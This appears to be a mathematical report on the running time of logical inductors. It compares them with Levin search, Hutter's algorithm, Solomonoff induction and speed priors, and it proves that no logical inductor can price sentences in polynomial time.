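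In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (1984), Levin describes the search as going through candidate solutions in order of a score, which is the length of a program that produces the candidate plus the logarithm of the program's running time. With base-2 logarithms, the 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps scores about 30, and so does a 25-bit program that takes 32 steps. According to *The program is still there* (2026), the running time of Levin search is at most a constant times 2 to the power of the lowest score.

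### How large the constant is

A 100-byte program is 800 bits long, so the factor in its bound is more than 10²⁴⁰. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) calls such factors astronomically large and describes a remedy that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. A solver can reuse parts of solutions to earlier problems, which shortens the descriptions of useful programs and halves the bound for each bit saved.

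Trevisan (2010) explains in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that no universal search can have a slowdown that is only polynomial in the length of the program unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved quickly. For any solution y, a program that simply prints y is only slightly longer than y. A universal search with a polynomial slowdown would be only polynomially slower than that program, so it would find a solution in polynomial time whenever one exists.

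### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search is useful only when checking a solution takes much less time than finding one. For multiplying two large matrices, Hutter knew of no check that was faster than the best multiplication algorithms. His algorithm checks programs instead of outputs. It starts from any program p* that solves the problem, however slowly, and looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that the main idea is to search the space of all proofs rather than the space of all programs.

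The algorithm runs three processes at once. The first uses 10% of the time to go through all proofs in a formal system. When a proof shows that some program p computes the same function as p* and never takes longer than a time bound t, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list. The second uses another 10% to calculate the listed time bounds for the current input and keep track of the lowest. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

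Hutter proves that the total time on input x is at most

5 × tₚ(x) + dₚ × (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ

for every program p that has such a proof, where tₚ is its proved time bound. The 5 comes from the doubling. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps add up to at most four times the steps the program needs, and dividing 4 by 80% gives 5.

The exponential factors are now in the other two terms. The constant cₚ is exponential in the length of the proof, so a proof of only 1,000 bits makes it more than 10³⁰² steps. The constant dₚ is exponential in the combined length of the program and its time bound, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound, which is often tiny. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous", but for large enough inputs the factor of 5 matters most. If some program provably multiplies n × n matrices in n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm already does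 so in five times that number plus lower-order terms, even if no one has found the program.

Hutter's theorem also applies to LIA. Once the orders of traders and prices are fixed, LIA computes a definite list of prices for each n. Hutter's algorithm would compute the same lists in at most about five times the best time anyone could prove for them, plus the extra terms. The theorem does not give that best time, and it does not cover logical inductors with different prices, some of which might be faster.

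### Why LIA's overhead is not constant

Levin search can stop as soon as one output passes the check. LIA has no comparable check, because whether a trader exploits the prices depends on all future days. A trader that is a million dollars ahead may never gain any more, and one that has made nothing for a billion days may start making money the next day. LIA therefore never identifies a winning trader. Each day it needs the formulas of all the active traders before it can set prices, and one more trader becomes active every day.

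Making decisions is easier in this respect than pricing sentences. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study an agent that chooses one option per round and receives a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation and comparing the reward with the promise. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the hypothesis's total shortfall in these tests keeps growing. No test is final, so the agent may have to keep testing forever, but it can choose when to test, whereas LIA has to respond to every active trader every day.

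Levin search and LIA both give exponentially smaller weights to longer or later programs, but Levin search uses the weights to divide time, while LIA uses them to divide money. In Levin search, a 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the steps, so the search may take a million times as long as the program does. LIA runs trader 20 up to its full time limit and then multiplies the trade by 2⁻²¹ (for a budget of $1). The small weight saves no computation, but it allows the trader a larger profit before LIA stops it.

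Levin's overhead for a given program is the same on every input, while LIA's overhead for a given trader keeps growing because LIA keeps adding slower traders to its list. This difference matters for asymptotic bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian define in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor k, its worst-case performance is at least as good as that of any other program in all sufficiently complex environments. The same k must work for every rival. Levin search doesn't quite guarantee this, since its bound gives a factor of 2²⁰ against a 20-bit program and 2¹⁰⁰ against a 100-bit program, but the factor for each rival is fixed. LIA would need a machine that became faster every day to keep up with even one fixed trader.

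### Sharing time among the traders

LIA could divide time the way Levin search does when it runs its traders. The following version is derived here from the two constructions.

List all Turing machines, without pairing them with polynomials. On day n, set aside a total of n^(log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, and give machine k

2^(−k) × n^(log log n)

of them. If the machine outputs a valid trading strategy in that time, use it. Otherwise, the machine makes no trade that day. The shares add up to at most the total, so running all the traders takes about n^(log log n) steps, apart from the work of switching between machines. This number is barely superpolynomial. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives n^(log n) as an example of a growth rate between polynomial and exponential, and n^(log log n) grows more slowly still.

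Every polynomial-time trader eventually gets enough time. If trader k needs at most c × nᵈ steps on day n, its share is large enough as soon as

n^(log log n − d) ≥ c × 2ᵏ

The right side is fixed, while the exponent on the left passes 1 on day 2^(2^(d+1)) and keeps growing, so the inequality holds from some day onwards.

For example, suppose trader 20 takes n³ steps. It needs n^(log log n − 3) to be at least 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. On day 200,000, log log n is about 4.14, and 200,000 to the power 1.14 is about 1.1 million. The exact day is about 198,000. From then on, the trader finishes every day, whereas in LIA it starts on day 20 if its time limit is high enough. The delay depends heavily on the degree of the polynomial:

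| Running time of trader 20 | Day from which it always finishes |
|---|---|
| n² | about 5,100 |
| n³ | about 198,000 |
| n⁴ | about 119 million |
| n⁵ | about 16 trillion |

These delays do not prevent the result from being a logical inductor. LIA already leaves out the first k − 1 days of trader k, so Garrabrant and colleagues have to show that a trader that exploits the prices still does so without those days. Their argument works for any finite number of missed days. On each missed day, the trader would have traded a limited number of shares for a limited amount of cash. These amounts add up to a number c, and in every plausible world the value of the shortened trader's holdings differs from the original's by at most c. If the original's value is bounded below but not above, so is the shortened trader's. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

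The delay can, however, increase the profit a trader makes before the inductor stops it. Suppose trader 20 takes n³ steps, trades at most one share a day and, without the delay, always risks less than $1. It might have bought shares in the first 198,000 days and sold them later. If the delay makes it miss the purchases, it makes only the sales, and its risk can rise to almost $200,000. If the budgets are $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on, with the weights 2^(−k) × 4^(−i) described earlier, it may need the budget of 2¹⁸ dollars, whose weight is 2⁻⁵⁶. The limit on its profit is then about 2 × 10¹⁷ dollars. With LIA's original weights, the limit would have almost 60,000 digits.

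Time-sharing also reduces the number of active traders. A machine whose share is less than one step cannot run, so only about log n × log log n machines are active on day n. On day 1,000,000, 86 machines are active, compared with a million in LIA, and together they take at most about 8 × 10²⁵ steps. The slow ordering in the previous section had a similar total, about 10³⁰, but it needed a list of polynomials and carefully placed gaps. With time-sharing, some machines may take slightly more than polynomial time, but this does no harm because the method for setting prices works against any computable trader.

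A smaller daily total would also work, as long as it eventually exceeded every polynomial. With n^(log log log n) steps, a trader that takes n³ steps would have to wait until after day 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. As with LIA's own list, no polynomial total would be enough. (No other design could bring a logical inductor's running time down to a polynomial either.)

Even with time-sharing, the overhead for a fixed trader is not constant. On day 1,000, running all the traders takes about 9,000 times as long as running a single trader that takes n² steps on day n. On day 1,000,000, it takes about 80 trillion times as long.

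### The steps that still cost more

Running all the traders therefore takes only barely superpolynomial time. As LIA is written, keeping them within their budgets and searching for prices takes far longer. Suppose trader 10 bets on a new digit of pi every day and takes n steps on day n. With time-sharing, it starts trading around day 72, so by day 1,000 it has traded more than 900 sentences. All the machines together run for about nine billion steps that day, but Budgeter would have to check more than 10²⁷⁰ assignments for this trader alone.

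Levin search could replace the blind search for prices, because finding them is a problem of the kind Levin considered. Once the reasoner has the combined trader's formula, it can test any proposed prices by calculating the largest possible gain, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Levin search would take at most a constant times as long as the best program needs to find such prices and test them. It would still be slow if every program for finding the prices is slow, and each test has to evaluate a formula that Budgeter may have made exponentially long.

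Levin search is less helpful for enforcing budgets. Budgeter has to determine whether a trade could lose too much in any plausible world. If such a world exists, Levin search can find and check it. The trader's budget is safe only if no such world exists, and in that case the search never stops. Trakhtenbrot stresses that Levin's theorem guarantees optimality only for inputs that have a solution. In 1984 he called it an open question whether any algorithm is optimal both when a solution exists and when it does not.

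## Comparison with Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes a predictor that sees a sequence one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol. The predictor runs indefinitely, whereas Levin search stops when it finds a program that solves the problem. Like LIA, the predictor draws on an infinite list of programs and gives most of them very small weights.

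### A weighted average of all computable hypotheses

A hypothesis ν is a computable probability distribution over infinite sequences, and ν(x) is the probability it gives to sequences that begin with the string x. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, define the predictor as the mixture

ξ(x) = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of w(ν) × ν(x)

The weight w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. After the string x, the predictor assigns probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x) to the next symbol being a.

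The weights sum to 1, and each w(ν) is at least 2^(−K(ν)). No term of the sum is negative, so dropping every term except the one for a particular hypothesis μ gives

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

for every string x. This property is called *dominance*. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns it into

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the predictor's total log loss, which grows by one bit each time the predictor gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that appears. The predictor's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is.

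Suppose a 20-bit hypothesis correctly predicts every bit of a sequence with certainty. Then ξ(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰. Whenever the predictor favours the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(x) falls by at least half. This can happen at most 20 times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that, for such sequences, the predictor's probabilities for the correct symbols fall short of 1 by a total of at most K × ln 2, or about 13.9 for this hypothesis.

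*General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* applies the mixture to games of chance. If any betting scheme is profitable, a gambler who relies on the mixture eventually makes a profit too. In logical induction, the reasoner takes the other side of the bets, and its guarantee limits what the gamblers can win.

### Why no program can compute the mixture

Suppose a program could compute ξ. A second program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit with the lower probability under ξ. If the second program is 1,000 bits long, dominance keeps ξ(x) at or above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for every prefix x of this sequence. But each bit has a probability of at most 1/2, so after 1,001 bits ξ(x) is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹. This is a contradiction, so no program computes ξ.

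A computer can approximate the mixture by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimates converge to the right values, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the computer can never determine how close they are. Solomonoff's predictor therefore has infinite overhead, even compared with a hypothesis that takes only n steps to make its nth prediction.

A close approximation can also lose most of the guarantee. Li and Teng take a sequence whose opening string has a small probability q under the mixture, and replace the next N predictions after that string with 50–50 guesses. On sequences drawn from the mixture itself, this adds at most q × N bits to the expected log loss. On the chosen sequence, each replaced prediction adds 1/2 to the total squared error. If q is 2⁻²⁰ and the permitted extra log loss is 0.01 bits, N can be 10,485, and the squared error grows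 by more than 5,200, whereas the exact mixture's expected total for a 20-bit hypothesis is at most 13.9. Averaged over all hypotheses by weight, the added squared error is only proportional to the extra log loss.

### Mixtures with limits on length and time

Keeping only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps makes the mixture computable. The mixture still dominates every remaining hypothesis. There are about 2ˡ such programs, so running them all takes about 2ˡ × t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about a billion steps. The running time of the version in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also has a factor for the length of the history, because it evaluates each program again on every earlier part of the sequence.

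The same work applies this idea to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that uses a Solomonoff mixture to choose its actions. In the limited version, AIXItl, each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXItl first checks every proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate the reward. In each cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. A cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps, but checking the proofs takes far longer, about 10³⁰⁷ steps if proofs can be up to 1,000 bits long.

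The factor 2ˡ stays fixed because longer or slower programs are never added. To cover every polynomial-time hypothesis, a predictor must raise both limits. One way to do this, calculated here from the definitions, is to allow programs of up to log n bits and n^(log log n) steps at step n. Until a hypothesis is added, and whenever it runs out of time, the predictor uses the mixture's prediction in its place. This leaves the hypothesis's weight unchanged, so from the step after which the hypothesis always finishes in time, the predictor loses at most K bits more than the hypothesis does. Step n takes about n × n^(log log n) steps of computation, which is barely superpolynomial. Time-sharing among LIA's traders gives a similar total, but LIA must also enforce budgets and find prices.

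### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another computable alternative in 2002. His *speed prior* includes programs of every length and speed but gives less weight to slow ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse his version, S_Fast, and introduce a second, S_Kt:

S_Kt(x) = the sum, over programs p that print x, of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x)

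A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a Levin score of about 30, which is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so it contributes about 2⁻³⁰. S_Fast counts the length twice, so the same program contributes about 2⁻⁵⁰, up to a constant factor.

The penalty for time weakens the guarantee slightly. If a 20-bit program generates the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, it contributes 2⁻²⁰/n² to S_Kt. By the halving argument, a predictor based on S_Kt makes at most 39 mistakes in the first 1,000 bits and 59 in the first million. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 20 in total.

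To calculate S_Fast or S_Kt to within a fixed percentage, Filan and colleagues run the phases of Levin search until the remaining programs can add very little. For S_Fast, the programs left after phase k contribute at most about 2^(−k). A string of n bits has a prior of at least roughly 2^(−2n), so slightly more than 2n phases are enough, and the total time is exponential. For S_Kt, long programs that run quickly still matter, and the bound on the remaining programs' contribution shrinks only like 2/k. The method may need about 2ⁿ phases, which takes double-exponential time.

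| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Proved running time for any n-bit string | Exponential | Double-exponential |
| Proved running time along a sequence that can be generated in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Polynomial-time sources it provably predicts well | Deterministic sequences | Deterministic sequences and random ones |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all strings. If one were, a polynomial-time program could always output the bit to which the prior gave a lower probability. Predicting with the prior would then fail on every bit, although it should produce only about log n mistakes in n bits on such a sequence. Filan and colleagues leave open how far the true running times lie below their upper bounds. They also describe a predictor by Vovk (1989) that runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose a polynomial in advance, and it can fail on sources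 that need a larger one.

### The corresponding guarantee for LIA

LIA has a form of dominance too, measured in dollars. Suppose trader k, with a budget of b dollars, has made a profit of V in some plausible world. The combined trader has made 2^(−k−b) × V from this trader, and has lost at most $2 on all the others. Its total profit stays below $1. Therefore

2^(−k−b) × V − 2 < 1, so V < 3 × 2^(k+b)

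The same limit applies to the original trader if it always risks less than b dollars from day k onwards. For k = 20 and b = 3, the limit is $25,165,824.

The number of mistakes this limit allows depends on how the trader bets, and it can be much closer to Solomonoff's 20 bits than the dollar figure suggests. Suppose LIA keeps pricing theorems at 50 cents, and trader 20 buys them, with each proof arriving before the next bet. If the trader stakes $1 each time, it gains $1 per mistake. It never risks as much as $2, so its profit stays below $3 × 2²², and LIA could make about 12.6 million of these mistakes. If the trader starts with $1 and stakes all its money each time, its money doubles with each mistake. Its profit after 24 mistakes would be about $16.8 million, which is over the limit, so LIA can make at most 23. For a trader that reinvests, the base-2 logarithm of the dollar limit, about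 k + b + 1.6, therefore limits the number of mistakes much as K does for Solomonoff induction.

However, k is a position in a list, whereas K is a length in bits. If LIA listed its traders in order of program length, about a million shorter programs could come before the first 20-bit program, and the limit on that trader's profit would have about 300,000 digits. Weights of 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff's mixture, would avoid such a large limit.

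### Kosoy's finite-time inequality

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, extends the method from logical sentences to sequences of observations. A forecaster publishes a probability distribution over its possible future observations, and gamblers bet against it. A bet pays an amount that depends on the outcome, minus the average of that amount under the forecast. Kosoy proves that for every continuous betting rule, some forecast gives probability only to the outcomes that pay the gambler most. The average then equals the maximum, so the gambler cannot gain on any outcome. Kosoy uses budgets and weights to combine a family of gamblers into one, as in LIA.

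The main theorem about these gamblers says only that none with limited losses can make an unlimited profit. Kosoy has also stated a finite-time inequality, which comes from keeping track of the amounts in the proof. Let u(k) be the weight of gambler k and v(c) the weight of a budget of c dollars. If gambler k has stayed above −b dollars up to step m, its profit up to step m is at most

A / ( u(k) × ( v(b+1) + v(b+2) + … ) )

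where A is the sum of u(j) × v(c) × c over all gamblers j and budgets c. This is the most that all of them together can lose.

With LIA's weights, A is 2 and the limit is 2 × 2^(k+b), or about $16.8 million for k = 20 and b = 3. LIA's limit is 3 × 2^(k+b) because its rational prices let the combined trader gain up to $1, while Kosoy's exact fixed point allows it no gain.

The inequality also shows that the limit need not grow exponentially. In the proof, Kosoy uses the weights u(k) = 1/(k+1)² and v(c) = 1/c³. For k = 20 and b = 3, these weights give a limit of about $30,000.

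Kosoy compares the inequality to the standard limits on mistakes in online learning, the study of predictors that learn from one observation at a time. The inequality limits how much a gambler can win, but not how long the forecaster takes to correct its mistakes.

### Why a weighted average is not enough

The probabilities a Solomonoff hypothesis gives do not depend on those of the mixture. Once m hypotheses have produced their probabilities, averaging them takes about m multiplications and additions. The trades made by LIA's traders depend on the prices, so LIA has no fixed numbers to average.

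The two methods agree in simple cases. If one trader buys 0.9 − p shares of φ at price p and another buys 3 × (0.5 − p), their trades cancel out at p = 0.6. This is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, with three times as much weight on 0.5.

Now suppose trader A buys 0.9 − p shares of φ at price p, and trader B buys 0.5 − q shares of ¬φ at price q. Without other traders, the prices would be 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4. Trader C has no opinion about φ, but whenever the prices add up to more than 1, it sells 2 × (p + q − 1) shares of both sentences. The three traders cancel out when

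0.9 − p = 2 × (p + q − 1) and 0.5 − q = 2 × (p + q − 1)

The solution is p = 0.74 and q = 0.34. Trader C sells 0.16 shares of each sentence and makes a guaranteed profit of about 1.3 cents a day from the other two traders, until their budgets restrict them. An average of probabilities could not include trader C, because it doesn't assign a probability to either sentence.

These equations are easy to solve because the formulas are linear. Since formulas are not linear in general, LIA has to search for a solution. This search takes computation that Solomonoff's mixture does not need, even when both methods run the same number of programs for the same time.

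In return, LIA can learn from programs that predict very little. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits may follow any rule. A gambler can bet on the repeated bits alone, whereas a Solomonoff hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits and can fail because of the unpredictable ones.

### The analogy with ensemble methods

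Garrabrant and colleagues use Solomonoff's theory to argue that an impractical algorithm can still be useful. Solomonoff induction consults many experts, rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity, as do many practical ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models. They hope logical induction will lead to practical methods in the same way. To test this, they suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices.

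The first half of the analogy has some support. Filan and colleagues list practical work that approximates ideas from this field, including methods for clustering and reinforcement learning, but warn that such applications are not easy to develop. Li and Teng describe 2024 work that trained neural networks on sequences from randomly chosen programs, with limits on length and running time, to approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

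LIA is computable and Solomonoff's predictor is not, but Kosoy objects that this is not the important difference. Solomonoff induction becomes computable if its programs have a time limit, and logical induction becomes uncomputable if its traders have none. LIA's limiting prices support this objection. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's probabilities, so they are uncomputable too, although each day's prices are computable.

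The objection is correct, and it makes the analogy less encouraging. With comparable time limits, Solomonoff's method still needs only an average, which takes little computation and which ensemble methods also use. A practical version of logical induction would also need an efficient way to find prices. Approximation may also be riskier for logical induction. Li and Teng's result shows that a predictor can do well on average and still fail badly in rare cases, and a trader can profit by betting only on those cases.

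## Why no logical inductor can run as fast as its traders

Better methods could make LIA much faster, but no logical inductor over a consistent theory that can represent computable functions can run in polynomial time. Such a theory, for example Peano arithmetic, can describe any computable function f and prove the correct value of f(n) for each n. If a reasoner computed its prices in polynomial time, a trader could compute them too and bet on sentences about those prices.

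### A bet on the price itself

Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.5". Such a sentence exists for every n by Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool for building sentences that refer to themselves, and a program can write it in polynomial time.

If the reasoner computes the price of χₙ on day n in polynomial time, a trader can run the reasoner's program to compute the price and determine from it whether χₙ is true.

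- If the price is below 0.5, χₙ is true, and the trader buys one share. At a price of 47 cents, it gains 53 cents.
- If the price is 0.5 or higher, χₙ is false, and the trader sells one share. At a price of 52 cents, it gains 52 cents.

In both cases the trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence.

The continuity rule forbids a strategy that jumps from buying to selling when the market price crosses 50 cents. This trader obeys the rule because it calculates the price before it writes its strategy. The strategy is then either "buy one share" or "sell one share", and a constant amount is a continuous function of the prices.

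The trader must also limit its risk by keeping only one bet open at a time, because the proof or disproof of χₙ may take a very long time to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same method in a trader that buys unproved theorems and never has more than one share outstanding.

On day n, the trader replays its history from day 1. For each day i up to n, it spends at most i steps generating theorems and checking whether they settle any open bet. If they do, or if no bet was open, it computes that day's price and bets again. This takes at most n price computations and about n² other steps, so the trader runs in polynomial time.

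An open bet can lose at most 50 cents, because the trader either pays less than 50 cents for a share that might turn out worthless or receives at least 50 cents for one that might cost it a dollar. Every settled bet has gained at least 50 cents, so after 1,000 settled bets the trader is at least $499.50 ahead in every plausible world, even with another bet still open.

Every bet eventually settles, because the price is the output of a computation and the theory can prove whether it is below 0.5. The deductive process therefore eventually produces enough theorems to decide χₙ. This may take 10¹⁰⁰ days, but the criterion has no deadline. The trader exploits the prices because its profit has no upper limit and its losses never exceed 50 cents. A reasoner with polynomial-time prices is therefore not a logical inductor.

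This trader fails to exploit LIA only because LIA is slow. On day n, LIA runs the trader, and the trader runs LIA. The trader reaches its time limit before its run of LIA finishes, so it makes no bet.

A shorter proof uses the theorem that prices approach 1 along any efficiently computable sequence of provable sentences. If prices could be computed in polynomial time, a program could efficiently list the true member of each pair χₙ and ¬χₙ, and the prices of the listed sentences would approach 1. A true χₙ has a price below 0.5, so χₙ could be true on only finitely many days. After the last of those days every χₙ would be false, and by the same theorem, applied to disprovable sentences, their prices would approach 0. This is a contradiction, because a false χₙ has a price of at least 0.5.

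### Slow on almost every day

The proof so far does not rule out a logical inductor that is fast on some days and slow on others. For instance, it could price χₙ within n⁵ steps whenever n is a power of ten and take far longer on all other days.

A trader can limit how long it runs the reasoner's program. On each day n when it has no open bet, it runs the program for at most n⁵ steps. If the program finishes, the trader bets as before, and otherwise it makes no trade that day. If the program finished in time on infinitely many days, the trader would make infinitely many winning bets. So a logical inductor takes more than n⁵ steps on all but finitely many days, and the same argument works for every other exponent. The result has to allow for finitely many exceptions because a logical inductor may publish arbitrary prices on finitely many days.

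Republishing old prices does not help either. Suppose a program runs LIA for n steps on day n and publishes the latest price list that LIA has finished. Each day then takes little computation, and every sentence's price converges to the same limit as in LIA. But the prices reflect patterns too late, and the trader can run this program too, so the market is not a logical inductor.

No polynomial-time program can even estimate a logical inductor's prices to within 40 cents on every sentence, because a trader could use the estimates to exploit it. Suppose such a program exists, and let the sentence now be "the *estimate* for this sentence on day n is below 0.5". A trader that runs the program can compute whether the sentence is true. If it is true, the actual price is below 90 cents and buying gains more than 10 cents. If it is false, the actual price is at least 10 cents and selling gains at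 least that much.

The main idea of the proof appears in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, an online post answering Sam Eisenstat's question of whether averaging the prices of two logical inductors over the same deductive process always gives another logical inductor. The post takes an inductor that needs f(n) steps on day n and builds a second one that no trader running in time polynomial in f(n) can exploit. Such traders can run the first inductor and find out which of its self-referential sentences are true, so the second inductor learns to price those sentences near 0 or 1. The first prices them near 1/2. The average is therefore near 3/4 for true sentences and 1/4 for false ones, and a simple trader gains about a quarter of a dollar per share.

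If f were a polynomial, the traders that can settle these sentences would be ordinary e.c. traders, and they would exploit the first inductor. The post does not draw this conclusion. This report derives the explicit proof, the version with a clock, and the result on estimates.

### Paradox Resistance and the time hierarchy

Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in a theorem called Paradox Resistance, that if χₙ is the sentence "my price on day n is below p", then a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows.

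"Logical Induction" uses an example to illustrate how a reasoner should treat claims about its own future probabilities. A friend who owns a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your confidence should rise. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

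A logical inductor's price ends up just below 80 cents about 80% of the time, as far as any efficient trader can tell. If it were below 80 cents 90% of the time in some recognizable pattern, a trader could pay about 80 cents for shares worth 90 cents on average.

Paradox Resistance therefore lets traders approximate the price of χₙ without computing it. With the threshold at 0.5, they know that the price is close to 50 cents. But they cannot work out in polynomial time whether it is slightly above or slightly below 50 cents, and this information is worth about 50 cents per share.

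The result is closely related to the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem states that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot. The usual proof constructs a program that runs any given fast program and then outputs the opposite answer. The sentence χₙ works against the reasoner in a similar way, since it is true exactly when the reasoner's price for it is low.

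Every logical inductor thus provides an example of the hierarchy theorem. Computing the price determines whether χₙ is true, but no polynomial-time program can do this for every n. Such a problem may be only slightly beyond polynomial time, since the theorem also shows that some problems can be solved in n^(log log n) steps but not in polynomial time.

### Markets that compute their traders

Without time limits, neither a trader nor a market always has the advantage. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves that for every computable trader there is a computable sequence of prices on which the trader never makes a profit. The trader chooses its position before each price change, so a program that contains the trader's code can calculate the position and move the price the opposite way.

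Suppose a share's price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each day. If the trader holds one share on the first day, the price falls to 90 and the trader loses 10. If it bets against the share on the second day, the price rises to 99 and it loses another 9.

Svozil also proves the converse. If a computable program determines the prices and they change every day, a trader with that program can compute each change in advance and profit from it. The trader against χₙ works the same way. The two sides cannot both succeed in the same market, because each would have to finish computing the other's move first.

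These results concern computability and place no limit on running time. Svozil assumes that the trader always finishes, but not that it does so quickly, and notes that the countermarket need not be efficient. He also builds a separate market for each trader. No single market could make every position lose, since a trader who always holds the share and one who always bets against it cannot both lose on the same price change. A logical inductor is a single market for all e.c. traders, and it only has to keep their profits bounded.

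Svozil's countermarket needs the trader's exact position, because a program that receives only better and better approximations may never be able to determine whether the position is positive, negative or zero. He describes a trader, with positions given only by such approximations, that gains on at least one day on every computable price path whose daily changes all have the same percentage size. On some such path, however, its total profit never rises above zero. Svozil describes his proofs as expository reformulations of known ideas.

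### An exponential bound from repeated squaring

A much stronger bound holds on some days for traders as the 2016 paper defines them. It comes from the repeated squaring that made parts of LIA so slow, and it applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can represent computable functions.

On day n, a trader can define the number K = 2^(2ⁿ) in about n short lines. It then trades this many shares of χₙ, where p stands for the price:

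2K × (1/2 − p) − 1, but never more than 1 or less than −1

The trader sells one share if the price is 1/2 or higher, and buys one share if the price is 1/2 − 1/K or lower. Between these two prices, the amount it trades changes steadily with the price, so the rule is continuous. The trader does not need to compute the price, and it waits for each bet to settle before making another.

This trader makes the right bet unless the price lies strictly between 1/2 − 1/K and 1/2. A fraction with denominator q either equals 1/2 or differs from it by at least 1/(2q). A price in that range must therefore have a denominator larger than K/2, and such a denominator has at least 2ⁿ binary digits.

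If the reasoner stopped publishing such prices after some day, every later bet would gain at least 50 cents, and the trader would exploit the market. So a logical inductor publishes a price with at least 2ⁿ binary digits on infinitely many days n. Writing out such a price takes more than a million steps on day 20 and more than 10¹⁵ on day 50. A trader that does n² squarings raises the bound to 2^(n²), and for every fixed d, the running time exceeds 2^(nᵈ) on infinitely many days.

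This bound, also derived here, assumes that the reasoner writes prices as ordinary fractions. It also holds only on infinitely many days, because the trader cannot predict when its bet will be wrong, whereas the polynomial bound holds on all but finitely many days.

The exponential bound depends on trading rules having reusable variables. Without them, a rule would need about 2ⁿ factors of 2 to produce the same number, and no polynomial-time trader could write it. The trader that computes the price of χₙ doesn't need reusable variables, so the polynomial bound holds without them.

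### How small the gap could be

Suppose traders must write their formulas out in full, using each variable at most once. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the definition of a trader is flexible and suggest other restrictions, such as allowing only piecewise-linear rules. Some important traders survive this one. The trader that proves convergence refers to its own earlier holdings, and copying them out twice a day would double the formula's length every day. If a is the fraction of its remaining purchases the trader makes today and b the fraction of its holdings it sells, its new holdings are

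(old holdings) × (1 − a − b) + a

The old holdings appear only once, so the formula's length grows in proportion to n. Whether every theorem about logical inductors still holds under the restriction is a separate question.

With this restriction, a logical inductor could run in barely superpolynomial time if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. The argument below follows LIA's construction, with a few changes.

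Time-sharing runs all the traders in about N = n^(log log n) steps, so their formulas have a total length of at most about N. The remaining steps would then take time polynomial in N.

To enforce a budget, the reasoner checks whether there is a plausible world in which a trader loses too much. A proposed world is easy to check if the deductive process has released few enough theorems, for example only those it can find in n steps. If P = NP, the reasoner can then determine in time polynomial in N whether such a world exists. It can calculate the scaling factor separately for each set of prices it considers, instead of writing out Budgeter's long scaling formula.

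The reasoner searches for prices in a similar way, fixing one digit at a time by checking whether some acceptable set of prices begins with certain digits. For 1,000 sentences whose prices have 500 binary digits each, this takes about 500,000 checks instead of a search through 2^(500,000) possibilities.

This works only if suitable prices have a moderate number of digits. Formulas without repeated squaring help, because they cannot respond too sharply to the prices. But Budgeter divides by the money a trader has left, and when that amount is a tiny fraction of a cent, a small change in price can cause a large change in the trade. The smallest amount a trader can have left depends on the digits of earlier prices, so the number of digits needed could multiply from day to day.

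Changing the budget rule so that the reasoner stops a trader once it has lost half its budget avoids this. An active trader then always has at least half its budget left. The trader still cannot lose more than its full budget, and for any trader with limited losses, some budget is large enough that the rule never affects it. With this change, the number of digits stays polynomial in N.

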